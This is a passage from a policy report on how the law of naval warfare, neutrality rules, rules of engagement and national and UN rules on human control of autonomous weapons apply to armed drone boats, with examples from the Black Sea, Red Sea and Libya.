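| | Drone boat as a warship | Drone boat as a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from seizure in peacetime | Yes | Not as a weapon, but perhaps as a government vessel |
| Passage through foreign territorial waters | Yes, if it is peaceful | No right of its own |
| Stopping and capturing merchant ships | Allowed in law, hard in practice | Not allowed |
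| An attack on the boat | May justify force in self-defence | Does not by itself justify force in self-defence |

The American claim that the glider was immune depended on the 60-kilogram craft counting as a ship, a word that treaties define in different ways. The glider did not have to be a warship, because government ships on non-commercial service are also immune. Chen and Li (2026) write in *The implications of military unmanned maritime vehicles* that flexible classification creates a large "gray zone" that states can use. Immunity matters mainly between states at peace. Because Russia and Ukraine are at war, Russia may legally keep any Ukrainian drone boat it captures.

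Under the American reading, a drone boat can be a warship, so a state that destroys one may have carried out an armed attack, which would allow the owner to respond with force. That is much harder to argue if the boat is classed as a weapon.

In war, only warships may attack other vessels or capture merchant ships. Ukraine's drone boats can still be lawful because, if a boat is a weapon, the forces that launch it exercise the right to attack, as they would with a missile battery on the coast. The "mother ship" that the SBU says launched the boats at Benghazi is a bigger legal problem. Under the Newport Manual, a naval auxiliary, such as a supply ship, may provide sensor or weather data for an attack but may not control it. If the mother ship was a freighter that Ukraine had not formally converted into a warship, the launch may have broken the law even though the target was a Russian corvette.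 The SBU has not published the ship's name or status.

*From technology to law* also compares drone boats with mines. A 1907 Hague convention requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the navy that laid it loses control, and a torpedo to become harmless if it misses. The study proposes the same one-hour limit for drone boats that lose contact with their operators. This limit would have required Ukraine to build a disarming device into the boat that exploded in Constanța, though the device might not have prevented the explosion if the link had failed only minutes earlier. The limit would also conflict with Marchant's proposal that jammed boats keep going and find targets themselves.

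The International Maritime Organization's new code for autonomous ships will not settle these questions, because it applies only to commercial ships. IMO (2026) announced its adoption on 21 May. It excludes warships, as the main treaty on ship safety does, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which cites the draft that negotiators worked from. The code has been in force since 1 July as voluntary guidance, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a mandatory version should follow in January 2032. The code may still affect warships indirectly, because governments have now accepted that people can run a merchant ship from shore, and supporters of remotely crewed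 warships can point to that.

### Lawful attacks on merchant ships

The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (Doswald-Beck, 1995) treats merchant ships as civilian objects. A belligerent may attack one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. The manual lists acts that can make an enemy merchant ship a target, such as laying mines, cutting seabed cables, carrying troops or resupplying warships.

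Neutral ships have more protection. If a belligerent suspects a neutral ship of carrying contraband (goods that help the enemy fight) or running a blockade, it must first order the ship to stop, and it may attack on those grounds only if the ship clearly refuses or resists. A neutral ship that directly helps the enemy's forces may be attacked on the same terms as an enemy ship.

The conditions for capturing a ship are looser than those for attacking one. A belligerent may capture an enemy merchant ship outside neutral waters whatever its cargo, and a neutral one for carrying contraband or breaching a blockade. A ship's flag is only initial evidence of whether it is enemy or neutral. In the Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* (2025), Heintschel von Heinegg finds good reasons to think that the Kairos and the Virat worked for the Russian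 government, which would make them enemy ships. RUSI adds that both had falsely claimed the Gambian flag. Ukraine could therefore probably have captured them. Attacking them instead was lawful only if they were military targets, which depends on whether earning money for a war counts as contributing to military action.

The United States holds that objects that help pay for an enemy's war can be lawful targets, and calls them "war-sustaining". Critics reply that almost any economic activity helps pay for a war, so the argument would let an enemy attack almost anything. Casey Biggerstaff, an American officer who teaches law at West Point, proposes a middle position in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). He would require a traceable link between the object and military operations, and thinks the link is easier to show when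 a state depends heavily on one source of income. He cites the head of the SBU, who equates Russia's oil industry with about 90% of its defence budget. Biggerstaff is writing about refineries and export terminals, and he still considers it unclear whether attacks made purely to cut revenue are lawful.

A single tanker has a weaker link to Russia's war effort than the oil trade as a whole. The $90 million cargo of the Aframax Rio was worth less than a tenth of one per cent of Russia's yearly military spending, and only part of the price would have reached the state. Ukraine can argue that it is attacking the whole trade, and that the law lets a commander judge the advantage of an attack as a whole. It is disputed how far that rule extends from one attack to a campaign lasting months.

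Heintschel von Heinegg thinks that states are starting to accept the American view, because hardly any government except Hungary's and Kazakhstan's objected to Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil exports. That silence is poor evidence, since the UN's International Law Commission treats silence as acceptance only where the circumstances called for a reaction, and Ukraine's allies had political reasons to keep quiet.

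After hitting the Qendil in December 2025, Ukraine's security service (SBU) said that Russia used the tanker to earn money for the war and called it an "absolutely legitimate target", according to Defense-Aerospace's *Ukraine Targets Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker Qendil With Drone Attack*. Deputy Prime Minister Oleksii Kuleba was more careful in a June 2026 letter to the IMO, raising "legitimate questions" about whether shadow tankers were only doing ordinary business, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine argues Russia's shadow fleet should be treated as military targets*. Russia had written to the IMO earlier that month to accuse Ukraine of terrorism over the Arctic Metagaz, according to Babel's *Ukraine calls for recognition of Russia's shadow fleet as legitimate military target*. Lloyd's List's *Ukraine’s right to take out shadow fleet tankers is legal grey area* warns that a naval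 attack on any merchant ship could be a war crime.

The law of war applies equally to the aggressor and the victim, so an argument that permits attacks on Russian oil shipments can also permit attacks on Ukrainian grain shipments, which earn Ukraine foreign currency. Russia has instead claimed that ships bound for Ukraine may carry military cargo. Suspicion alone does not meet the San Remo test, and Russia is not known to have ordered the Golden Leo to stop before attacking it. The second edition of the Newport Manual concludes that Russia's danger zone does not permit attacks on civilian or neutral ships inside it, and the same must hold for Ukraine's. Even the American argument hardly applies to the Yasa Polaris, which was waiting near a terminal that mainly ships Kazakh oil.

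The Houthis had the weakest case. According to Geoffrey Till of RSIS, they claimed that they had given warnings and could not practicably inspect ships at sea. But they boarded the Galaxy Leader, so inspection was sometimes possible. They were also not a recognised government, and the right to search neutral ships belongs to states at war with each other. Neither manual permits attacking a ship because its owner's other ships call at Israeli ports.

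### Warning, search and rescue

A belligerent that cannot bring a captured merchant ship into port may sink it, but only after taking the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers to a place of safety. States wrote this rule down in 1930 and repeated it in 1936, mainly because of submarines, which had little room for survivors. Lifeboats count as safe only if land or another ship is close enough in the prevailing weather. Both sides broke the rule on a large scale in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it, but did not base his sentence on those breaches because Britain and the United States had fought in a similar way.

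Drone boats are even less able than submarines to move a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. Heintschel von Heinegg writes that Ukraine could not have justified the attacks on the Kairos and the Virat as the sinking of captured ships, because it used uncrewed boats and apparently made no effort to move the crews to safety. That leaves only the disputed claim that the tankers were military targets. A navy with crewed ships can seize a tanker instead, as American forces reportedly did in the Indian Ocean in April 2026 with the Tifani, which was carrying Iranian oil. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* points out that seizure is also open to legal challenge, because such ships are formally neutral. However, it was much less dangerous for the crew than an explosion in the engine room.

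The operator of an uncrewed boat can carry out part of a visit and search by radioing a ship to stop, following it for hours and watching whether the crew obeys. Checking the cargo and papers requires people on board, which is why Russia landed a team by helicopter to inspect the Sukru Okan. Till calls that inspection "perfectly legal" despite Ukraine's protests. The San Remo Manual also lets a belligerent divert a merchant ship to a port if a search at sea would be impossible or unsafe. Ukraine could in theory have used drone boats to order tankers to Odesa, and if a tanker had refused without justification, Ukraine would have had a stronger legal case for attacking it. However, the warning would also have given the tanker time to call for Russian help.

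Merchant sailors are civilians, but they may lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities or by serving on a ship that has become a military target, according to Contrario ICL's *When War Reaches the Sea, Who Protects Civilian Sailors?* (2026). An attacker may hit such a ship, but must still weigh the likely deaths against the military advantage and take feasible precautions, such as attacking when fewer people are aboard.

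After an engagement, the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to take "all possible measures" to find and collect shipwrecked people. The Corsair's rescue of two American airmen shows that a drone boat can pick up a few survivors, but a one-way attack drone is destroyed in its attack, and no small boat could take the 25 people from the Kairos. At a minimum, an operator can send the position to the nearest rescue centre at once. A fully autonomous boat could send an automatic message. It would have more trouble following the rule that forbids attacks on lifeboats and on ships that have surrendered, because nobody would be watching to notice either.

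### Neutral ports and waters

Belligerents may not fight in a neutral state's ports or territorial waters, or use them as a base for attacks elsewhere. The San Remo Manual lets a neutral state give a belligerent's warship enough fuel to reach a home port, but limits the ship's stay to 24 hours unless damage or bad weather prevents it from leaving. The neutral state must try to stop violations with the means it has. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* reports that Sri Lanka and India interned two Iranian naval ships and their crews in 2026, which kept the ships out of the war without combat.

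The authorities in Benghazi had probably let the Merkury overstay, since it was there for several days, but an opponent must still notify the neutral state and allow it a reasonable time to act before using force in the port. Even then, it may use only the force strictly necessary, and only against a serious and immediate threat that it cannot deal with in another way. Ukraine is not known to have given notice, and a corvette moored in Libya was hardly an immediate threat to it. Libya's complaint about its sovereignty is therefore well founded. Ukraine could reply that notice would have been pointless because the recognised government had no control over Benghazi, but it could also have waited for the ship to leave.

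If Ukraine did launch the boats from western Libya, it broke the rules a second time by using neutral territory as a base, and the government in Tripoli also broke them if it knew. Russia could then invoke the same procedure against the Ukrainians there.

Russia's attacks inside Romanian territorial waters in November were unlawful whatever the ships were carrying. Moscow could argue that Romania gave up its neutrality by helping Ukraine. The San Remo Manual expressly allows neutral states to help the victim of aggression once the Security Council has identified the aggressor, but Russia can veto that finding. Many Western governments claim a wider right to help. Even if that claim is wrong, Russia would have had to meet the same requirements of notice and necessity, and freighters carrying grain were no immediate threat to it.

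The rules are much looser beyond territorial waters. Belligerents may fight in a neutral state's exclusive economic zone if they show due regard for its rights there, including those over fishing and the marine environment. The Kairos and the Virat were in Türkiye's zone and the Sparta II was in international waters off Finland, so their location did not make the attacks on them unlawful. Türkiye and Finland had better grounds to complain about danger to their coasts and shipping than about a breach of neutrality.

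## Rules of engagement and human control that states have adopted

The law of naval warfare limits what a commander may attack, and governments usually set tighter limits in their rules of engagement. They mostly keep these rules secret, because an enemy who knew exactly when a ship may fire could stay just short of that point. They have published more about how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons.

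The published documents differ in how binding they are. An order binds a government's own forces, and the government can punish an officer who breaks it. A published policy describes what a government intends to do, and the government can drop it unilaterally. A political declaration is a promise between governments that no court can enforce. A proposal binds nobody until states accept it. By early December 2026, the most detailed public order on autonomy in weapons was American, and no government appeared to have published an order specifically for naval drones.

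### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires American forces and the offices that buy their weapons to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version contained the same phrase, and Arms Control Today pointed out that the 2023 revision again left it undefined. American officials have defended the vagueness, arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. The phrase does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander who launches a weapon knowing how it behaves and what is in the area may have exercised enough judgment for the whole attack.

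The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A drone boat that homes in on a corvette an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if it needs little help on the way, while one that may attack any corvette it finds is autonomous.

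Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before forces may use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon can stay within the time and area limits its commander intends and that lawyers have reviewed it. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, except for the legal part.

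The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks and fire at objects such as missiles, not people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which is the closest the directive comes to a rule for naval drones. A supervised drone ship could therefore shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot.

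The directive also does not cover mines, so if the Navy took up Marchant's comparison and classified small attack boats as mines, a boat that picked its own targets could escape the review. There is no public sign that the Navy has done this. The Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Corsairs that hit Bandar Abbas needed approval, received a waiver or counted as semi-autonomous.

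### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the latest public version still appears to be the one from January 2023.

Other American decisions in 2026 point towards looser rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports an order requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their artificial intelligence models, which implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company that had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic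 mass surveillance.

Some senators want to write the directive's main requirements into law because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, provisions in the annual defence bill would require human judgment but don't explain what that would look like. They would also make the Pentagon report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress and share details of its safety tests. A Senate panel has approved the provisions, but both houses have to pass the same text before it can become law.

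Analysts disagree about how much the directive should change. Just Security published an argument for keeping the directive's structure but tightening its definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain from finding a target to hitting it, which would matter for groups of drone boats. If one boat's software labels a ship as hostile and a second boat attacks it, officials reviewing each boat alone might consider it harmless or semi-autonomous, even though the group together has chosen and attacked a target.

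It is also unclear who will apply the rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are now working to a timetable for it.

### When an American captain may fire

The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the latest publicly known version of the American standing rules of engagement in 2005, and part of it is public. A unit's commander has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force. If time and circumstances permit, the commander should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. Any force must be proportionate. The rules for particular operations, such as the blockade of Iran, are secret.

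Intent is harder to judge when an approaching boat has no crew to answer a radio call, wave or react to a warning shot. In 2020 the American naval command in the Middle East told mariners that it might treat armed vessels coming within 100 metres of its warships as a threat. Publishing a distance helps prevent inadvertent escalation, but a drone boat at 40 knots covers 100 metres in about five seconds, so a captain who waited until it was that close probably could not stop it.

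The public rules do not specify whether forces may fire to protect an uncrewed vessel, or whether the vessel may fire to protect itself. In 2022 American ships recovered all three Saildrones from Iran without shooting. Their restraint may reflect the rules or the captains' good judgment.

### What other governments have published

Britain's main directive is Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, which covers artificial intelligence throughout the armed forces. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, its standard is "appropriate human oversight". Under a 2022 British government policy paper, people can exercise control by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its limits in advance. Under that reading, a submerged drone that nobody can contact could comply with British policy if its limits were set in advance. Britain keeps its catalogue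 of rules of engagement secret.

NATO's principles for using artificial intelligence, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The allies choose rules of engagement for each operation from a common catalogue, and each ally can set stricter limits for its own forces. They do not normally publish the rules they choose.

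Russia accepts human control in principle but not any outside definition of it. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for a UN review conference, its delegate said that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control for themselves, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Earlier Russian papers mention limits on targets, area and time as ways to keep control. Russia has not published how it applies any of these limits to its own drone boats.

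Since 2018, China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but only on those that operate without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China. China has published no equivalent of the American directive.

Türkiye, whose companies build armed drone boats, said on 4 September 2026 that references to control and human judgment in the UN texts should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", according to a second United Nations transcript. Türkiye also holds that a weapon may carry out functions such as navigation and self-protection by itself within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. A supervised boat that returns fire would probably be allowed under this reading.

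Israel and Ukraine appear to have published no order on autonomy in weapons. Israel has long argued in the UN talks that existing law is sufficient. Ukraine's rules are known only from its operators' accounts, such as the 2023 instruction to leave a tanker alone, and from the targets it later attacked. Both countries endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023, as did Britain, Türkiye and more than 40 other governments. The endorsing governments promised that senior officials would oversee high-consequence uses and that people could deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Russia and China did not join.

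The table sets these documents beside the EU mission and the UN text, which come next.

| State or body | Document | What it requires of a human | Naval provisions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (order, 2023) | Appropriate judgment over the use of force, and senior approval of most autonomous weapons | Supervised weapons may defend uncrewed vessels without senior review | Waiver for urgent need; mines not covered |
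| United States | Standing rules of engagement (order, 2005) | A commander judges whether an act or intent is hostile | None public on drones | Rules for each operation are secret |
| United Kingdom | JSP 936 (order, 2024) and policy paper (2022) | Appropriate oversight, possibly through limits set in advance | None specific to drones | Depends on the context |
| NATO | Principles for artificial intelligence (policy, revised 2024) | Judgment, care and clear responsibility | None | Members apply their own rules |
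| Russia | Statements and papers in the UN talks (policy) | Control, in a form each state chooses | None | No outside standard |
| China | Papers in the UN talks (policy) | Some human involvement and a way to stop the weapon | None | Almost all existing weapons |
| Türkiye | Statement of September 2026 (policy) | A person authorises the limits of the mission | None, though it mentions navigation and self-protection | No constant direct control |
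| Israel | No published order known; 2023 declaration | Senior oversight and a way to deactivate | None | Not public |
| Ukraine | No published order known; 2023 declaration | Senior oversight and a way to deactivate | None | Not public |
| European Union | Aspides decision (binding on the mission, 2024) | Force must be necessary and proportionate | Protects ships from attack at sea | No strikes on land |
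| UN expert group | Agreed elements (proposal, 2026) | Control and human judgment | None known | Not binding |

### The Red Sea escorts

The missions protecting merchant ships from Houthi attacks provide the best public examples of rules for using force against drones at sea. The Council of the European Union set up Operation Aspides by a decision in February 2024. The decision allows the mission's ships to accompany merchant vessels and protect them against attacks from the air, on the surface or underwater, provided that force is necessary and proportionate. The ships may not attack targets on land, so a captain may sink a drone boat heading for a tanker but may not strike its launch site on shore. The detailed rules of engagement are secret.

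Operation Prosperity Guardian has no comparable founding text. The American defence secretary announced it in December 2023 and placed it under an existing multinational task force. Participating ships kept their national rules, and some governments, including France and Italy, preferred to keep their ships under national command. American officials described the operation as defensive. Three weeks later, the United States and Britain began bombing Yemen in a separate operation, invoking self-defence. Governments that did not want to take part in the bombing could therefore go on escorting ships.

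In resolution 2722 of January 2024, the UN Security Council took note of states' right to defend their vessels from attack. The resolution did not authorise force against Yemen. Eleven members voted in favour and four, including Russia and China, abstained.

On 30 January 2024 the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. A Phalanx can detect, track and fire at a target by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode. The American directive's exception for local defence covers such weapons, which navies had used for decades before the directive existed.

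In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which was serving with Aspides, fired two missiles at an unidentified aerial drone that turned out to be an American Reaper. Both missiles failed for technical reasons, so the drone survived. The Germans had asked their partners about the aircraft first, and people gave the order to fire. Human control did not prevent the mistake because those people did not know the drone was American. If it had been Iranian, the same mistake might have caused accidental escalation.

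Neither mission has published a separate rule for drone boats.

### Incidents at sea

Navies also have agreements about how to behave in peacetime. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the best-known one in 1972, after years in which their ships had collided and aimed weapons at each other. It requires ships to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. The two navies also met regularly to review complaints. Several other pairs of countries made similar agreements. In 2014 the navies of more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the non-binding Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which includes standard radio phrases.

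The 1972 agreement defines a warship much as the law of the sea does, so the dispute over whether a drone boat can be a warship also affects whether the agreement's protections and restrictions apply to it.

In 2021 the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military vehicles. No two navies are known to have signed one. Some of the old rules would be easy to adapt. Drones could carry a standard mark and light, and their owners could publish a radio frequency on which a person always answers. That might have shortened the 2022 Saildrone incident in the Red Sea.

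The ban on simulated attacks is harder to adapt to drones. A crewed ship can keep its guns pointed away, but a one-way attack drone is itself the weapon, so any fast approach looks like an attack. A minimum distance would probably work better, and it would have to be far more than 100 metres. Software could apply such a limit more reliably than an impulsive junior officer, but only if it identified the other vessel as a warship.

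Such an agreement would also not have covered some of the most likely encounters, because the United States has no incidents-at-sea agreement with Iran and the Houthis are not a state.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. An expert group worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026 and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. The report contains a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and passages on responsibility. States agreed on these "elements" without deciding whether they would become law.

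The description depends on what a weapon can do. Before the report was adopted, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the purpose a weapon was designed for does not matter. He also explained that a weapon can fall outside the description if the people planning an attack have themselves identified a particular group of targets, such as one formation of ships, and the weapon attacks within that group. If they specify only a category and the weapon decides which members of it to attack, the description applies. A boat sent against three corvettes that an operator has just watched leave harbour would thus differ from one sent to attack corvettes in general. A boat that people always steer might also count as autonomous if its software contains a mode for choosing targets.

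Türkiye accepted the text characterizing lethal autonomous weapon systems on the understanding that the description is provisional and that nothing in the elements creates new obligations. Its statement suggests that the text partly reflects consensus without agreement, a possibility raised in the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

States weakened the text to reach consensus. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final version has "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer comes before "control". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript of the debate. Brazil complained that the final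 text no longer mentioned the need for reliable, predictable and traceable weapons. Austria said that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

France listed what was still missing, including limits on a weapon changing the parameters of its own mission, and also wanted rules on new legal reviews for modified weapons. The United States agreed that the group needed more time on these reviews. They matter for drone boats because navies can update the boats' software far more often than they replace a hull.

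The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

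The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it. Both views are defensible, since the new mandate calls for a text but keeps the veto that led to the weaker draft. Singapore had warned in September that a treaty without the states that build and use these weapons would hardly be effective. Supporters of a treaty can reply that waiting for those states lets them control the timetable.

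The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions on the subject by majority vote, but they do not bind states. A committee of all members votes first, and the full Assembly votes a few weeks later.

| Year | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The 2023 resolution requested a report on the subject from the Secretary-General, and the 2024 one arranged consultations in New York. The 2025 one called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, a bigger change than the vote totals suggest. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*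 gives a figure lower than the vote totals for states that support a binding instrument or are open to one, so voting for a resolution does not commit a state to signing a treaty.

Neither the resolutions nor the known parts of the expert group's text contain a rule specific to naval drones. However, in August 2026 the ICRC (2026) made a proposal that would have a large effect at sea, recommending that autonomous weapons be restricted to targets that are military by nature. A corvette is military by nature, while a tanker can become a target only because of how it is used. Under that rule a fully autonomous boat could attack the Merkury but never the Kairos, even if lawyers concluded that Russia's oil income made tankers legitimate targets. The rule would also be easier to implement, because software can be trained to recognize a warship's shape more easily than to determine a voyage's purpose.

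The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. This would have little effect on attacks against ships, because these weapons target the ship rather than the sailors they kill.

### What the arms register misses

Through the UN Register of Conventional Arms, created in 1991, the General Assembly invites governments to voluntarily report the major weapons they import and export each year. This openness is meant to prevent one state from misjudging what another is buying.

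Naval drones mostly fall outside the register's warship category. According to García García and colleagues, it covers vessels of at least 500 tonnes, or smaller ones that can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. Most of the vessels they reviewed weigh 10 tonnes or less, and none with a known weight exceeds 500. One-way attack drones don't meet the 25-kilometre test either, because they launch nothing. A Sea Baby, which can carry its explosive charge 1,500 kilometres, does not count, while a small patrol boat with an ordinary anti-ship missile would.

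García García and colleagues put four options to the experts who were due to review the register in 2025:

- Governments could mark a vessel as uncrewed whenever it already meets the warship definition.
- The experts could lower the thresholds for tonnage and range.
- They could create a subcategory for armed uncrewed vessels, as earlier reviews did for uncrewed combat aircraft.
- They could create an entirely new category.

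The first option would change almost nothing, since so few drones meet the definition. Lower thresholds would cover more drones but also many small crewed boats, adding paperwork for governments that already report irregularly. A subcategory seems the most practical choice, because states have accepted one for aircraft. It could define drone boats by their range and the weight of their explosives, which describe the danger better than displacement. There is no public sign that the experts adopted any of the four options. In a General Assembly committee debate, Russia's delegate was sceptical about attempts to widen the register's scope, according to a United Nations transcript.

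A better register would help attribution a little. If governments reported sales of a boat like the Sargan-3000, investigators who found one would know which other states owned it. But the register would record few of the boats that have attacked ships. Ukraine builds its own, and governments can report domestic purchases as background information but don't have to. The Houthis assembled theirs largely from commercial parts, and no government would report smuggling weapons to them.

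### The rules applied to a boat that loses its link

Suppose a navy sends a one-way attack drone boat against an enemy corvette, and jamming cuts the link ten kilometres from the target. The requirements in the published rules depend mostly on whether a person had already picked the target.

If an operator had already selected the corvette, the American directive allows the boat to continue as a semi-autonomous weapon. Britain's policy and Türkiye's reading of the UN text would probably allow this too, because a person chose the target.

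If a semi-autonomous boat loses communications before anyone has selected a target, it may not select one itself. The 2012 version of the directive stated this explicitly for uncrewed platforms. The 2023 version has the same effect because, under its definitions, a boat that picks a new target when jammed is an autonomous weapon. The Navy could still use such a boat, as Marchant proposes, but only after the senior review or with a waiver. A sensible rule would also require a commander to enable that mode before each launch, though no published American text is known to require this for drone boats.

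The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else end it or seek an operator's input. A boat whose communications are jammed cannot contact an operator, so it must end the attack when it reaches either limit. The directive does not specify what happens next, so a boat that stops attacking and drifts with 850 kilograms of explosives aboard meets this requirement while still endangering passing ferries. A timer that disarms the charge, similar to the one-hour limit some lawyers have proposed, could prevent this.

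NATO's principles require a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves. Nobody can remotely deactivate a boat whose communications are jammed, so it could comply only through a preset timer or boundary. Under China's definition, the boat would be a weapon that nobody can stop, at least for a while, but it would still be acceptable unless it also attacked indiscriminately and taught itself new behaviour. Russia leaves the decision to each navy. The agreed UN elements require control and human judgment, but they omit France's limit on changes to mission parameters, which is the provision that would have covered a boat replacing its own target.

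Ukraine has published no rule for armed boats that go adrift, although it lost the boat that exploded in Constanța this way. The documents above mainly cover whom a boat may attack, and none is known to require its owner to warn nearby countries when it is adrift. The 1907 Hague convention on mines does require a warning for a comparable danger. A navy that can no longer watch over its anchored mines must notify shipowners and governments of the danger zone as soon as military needs allow.
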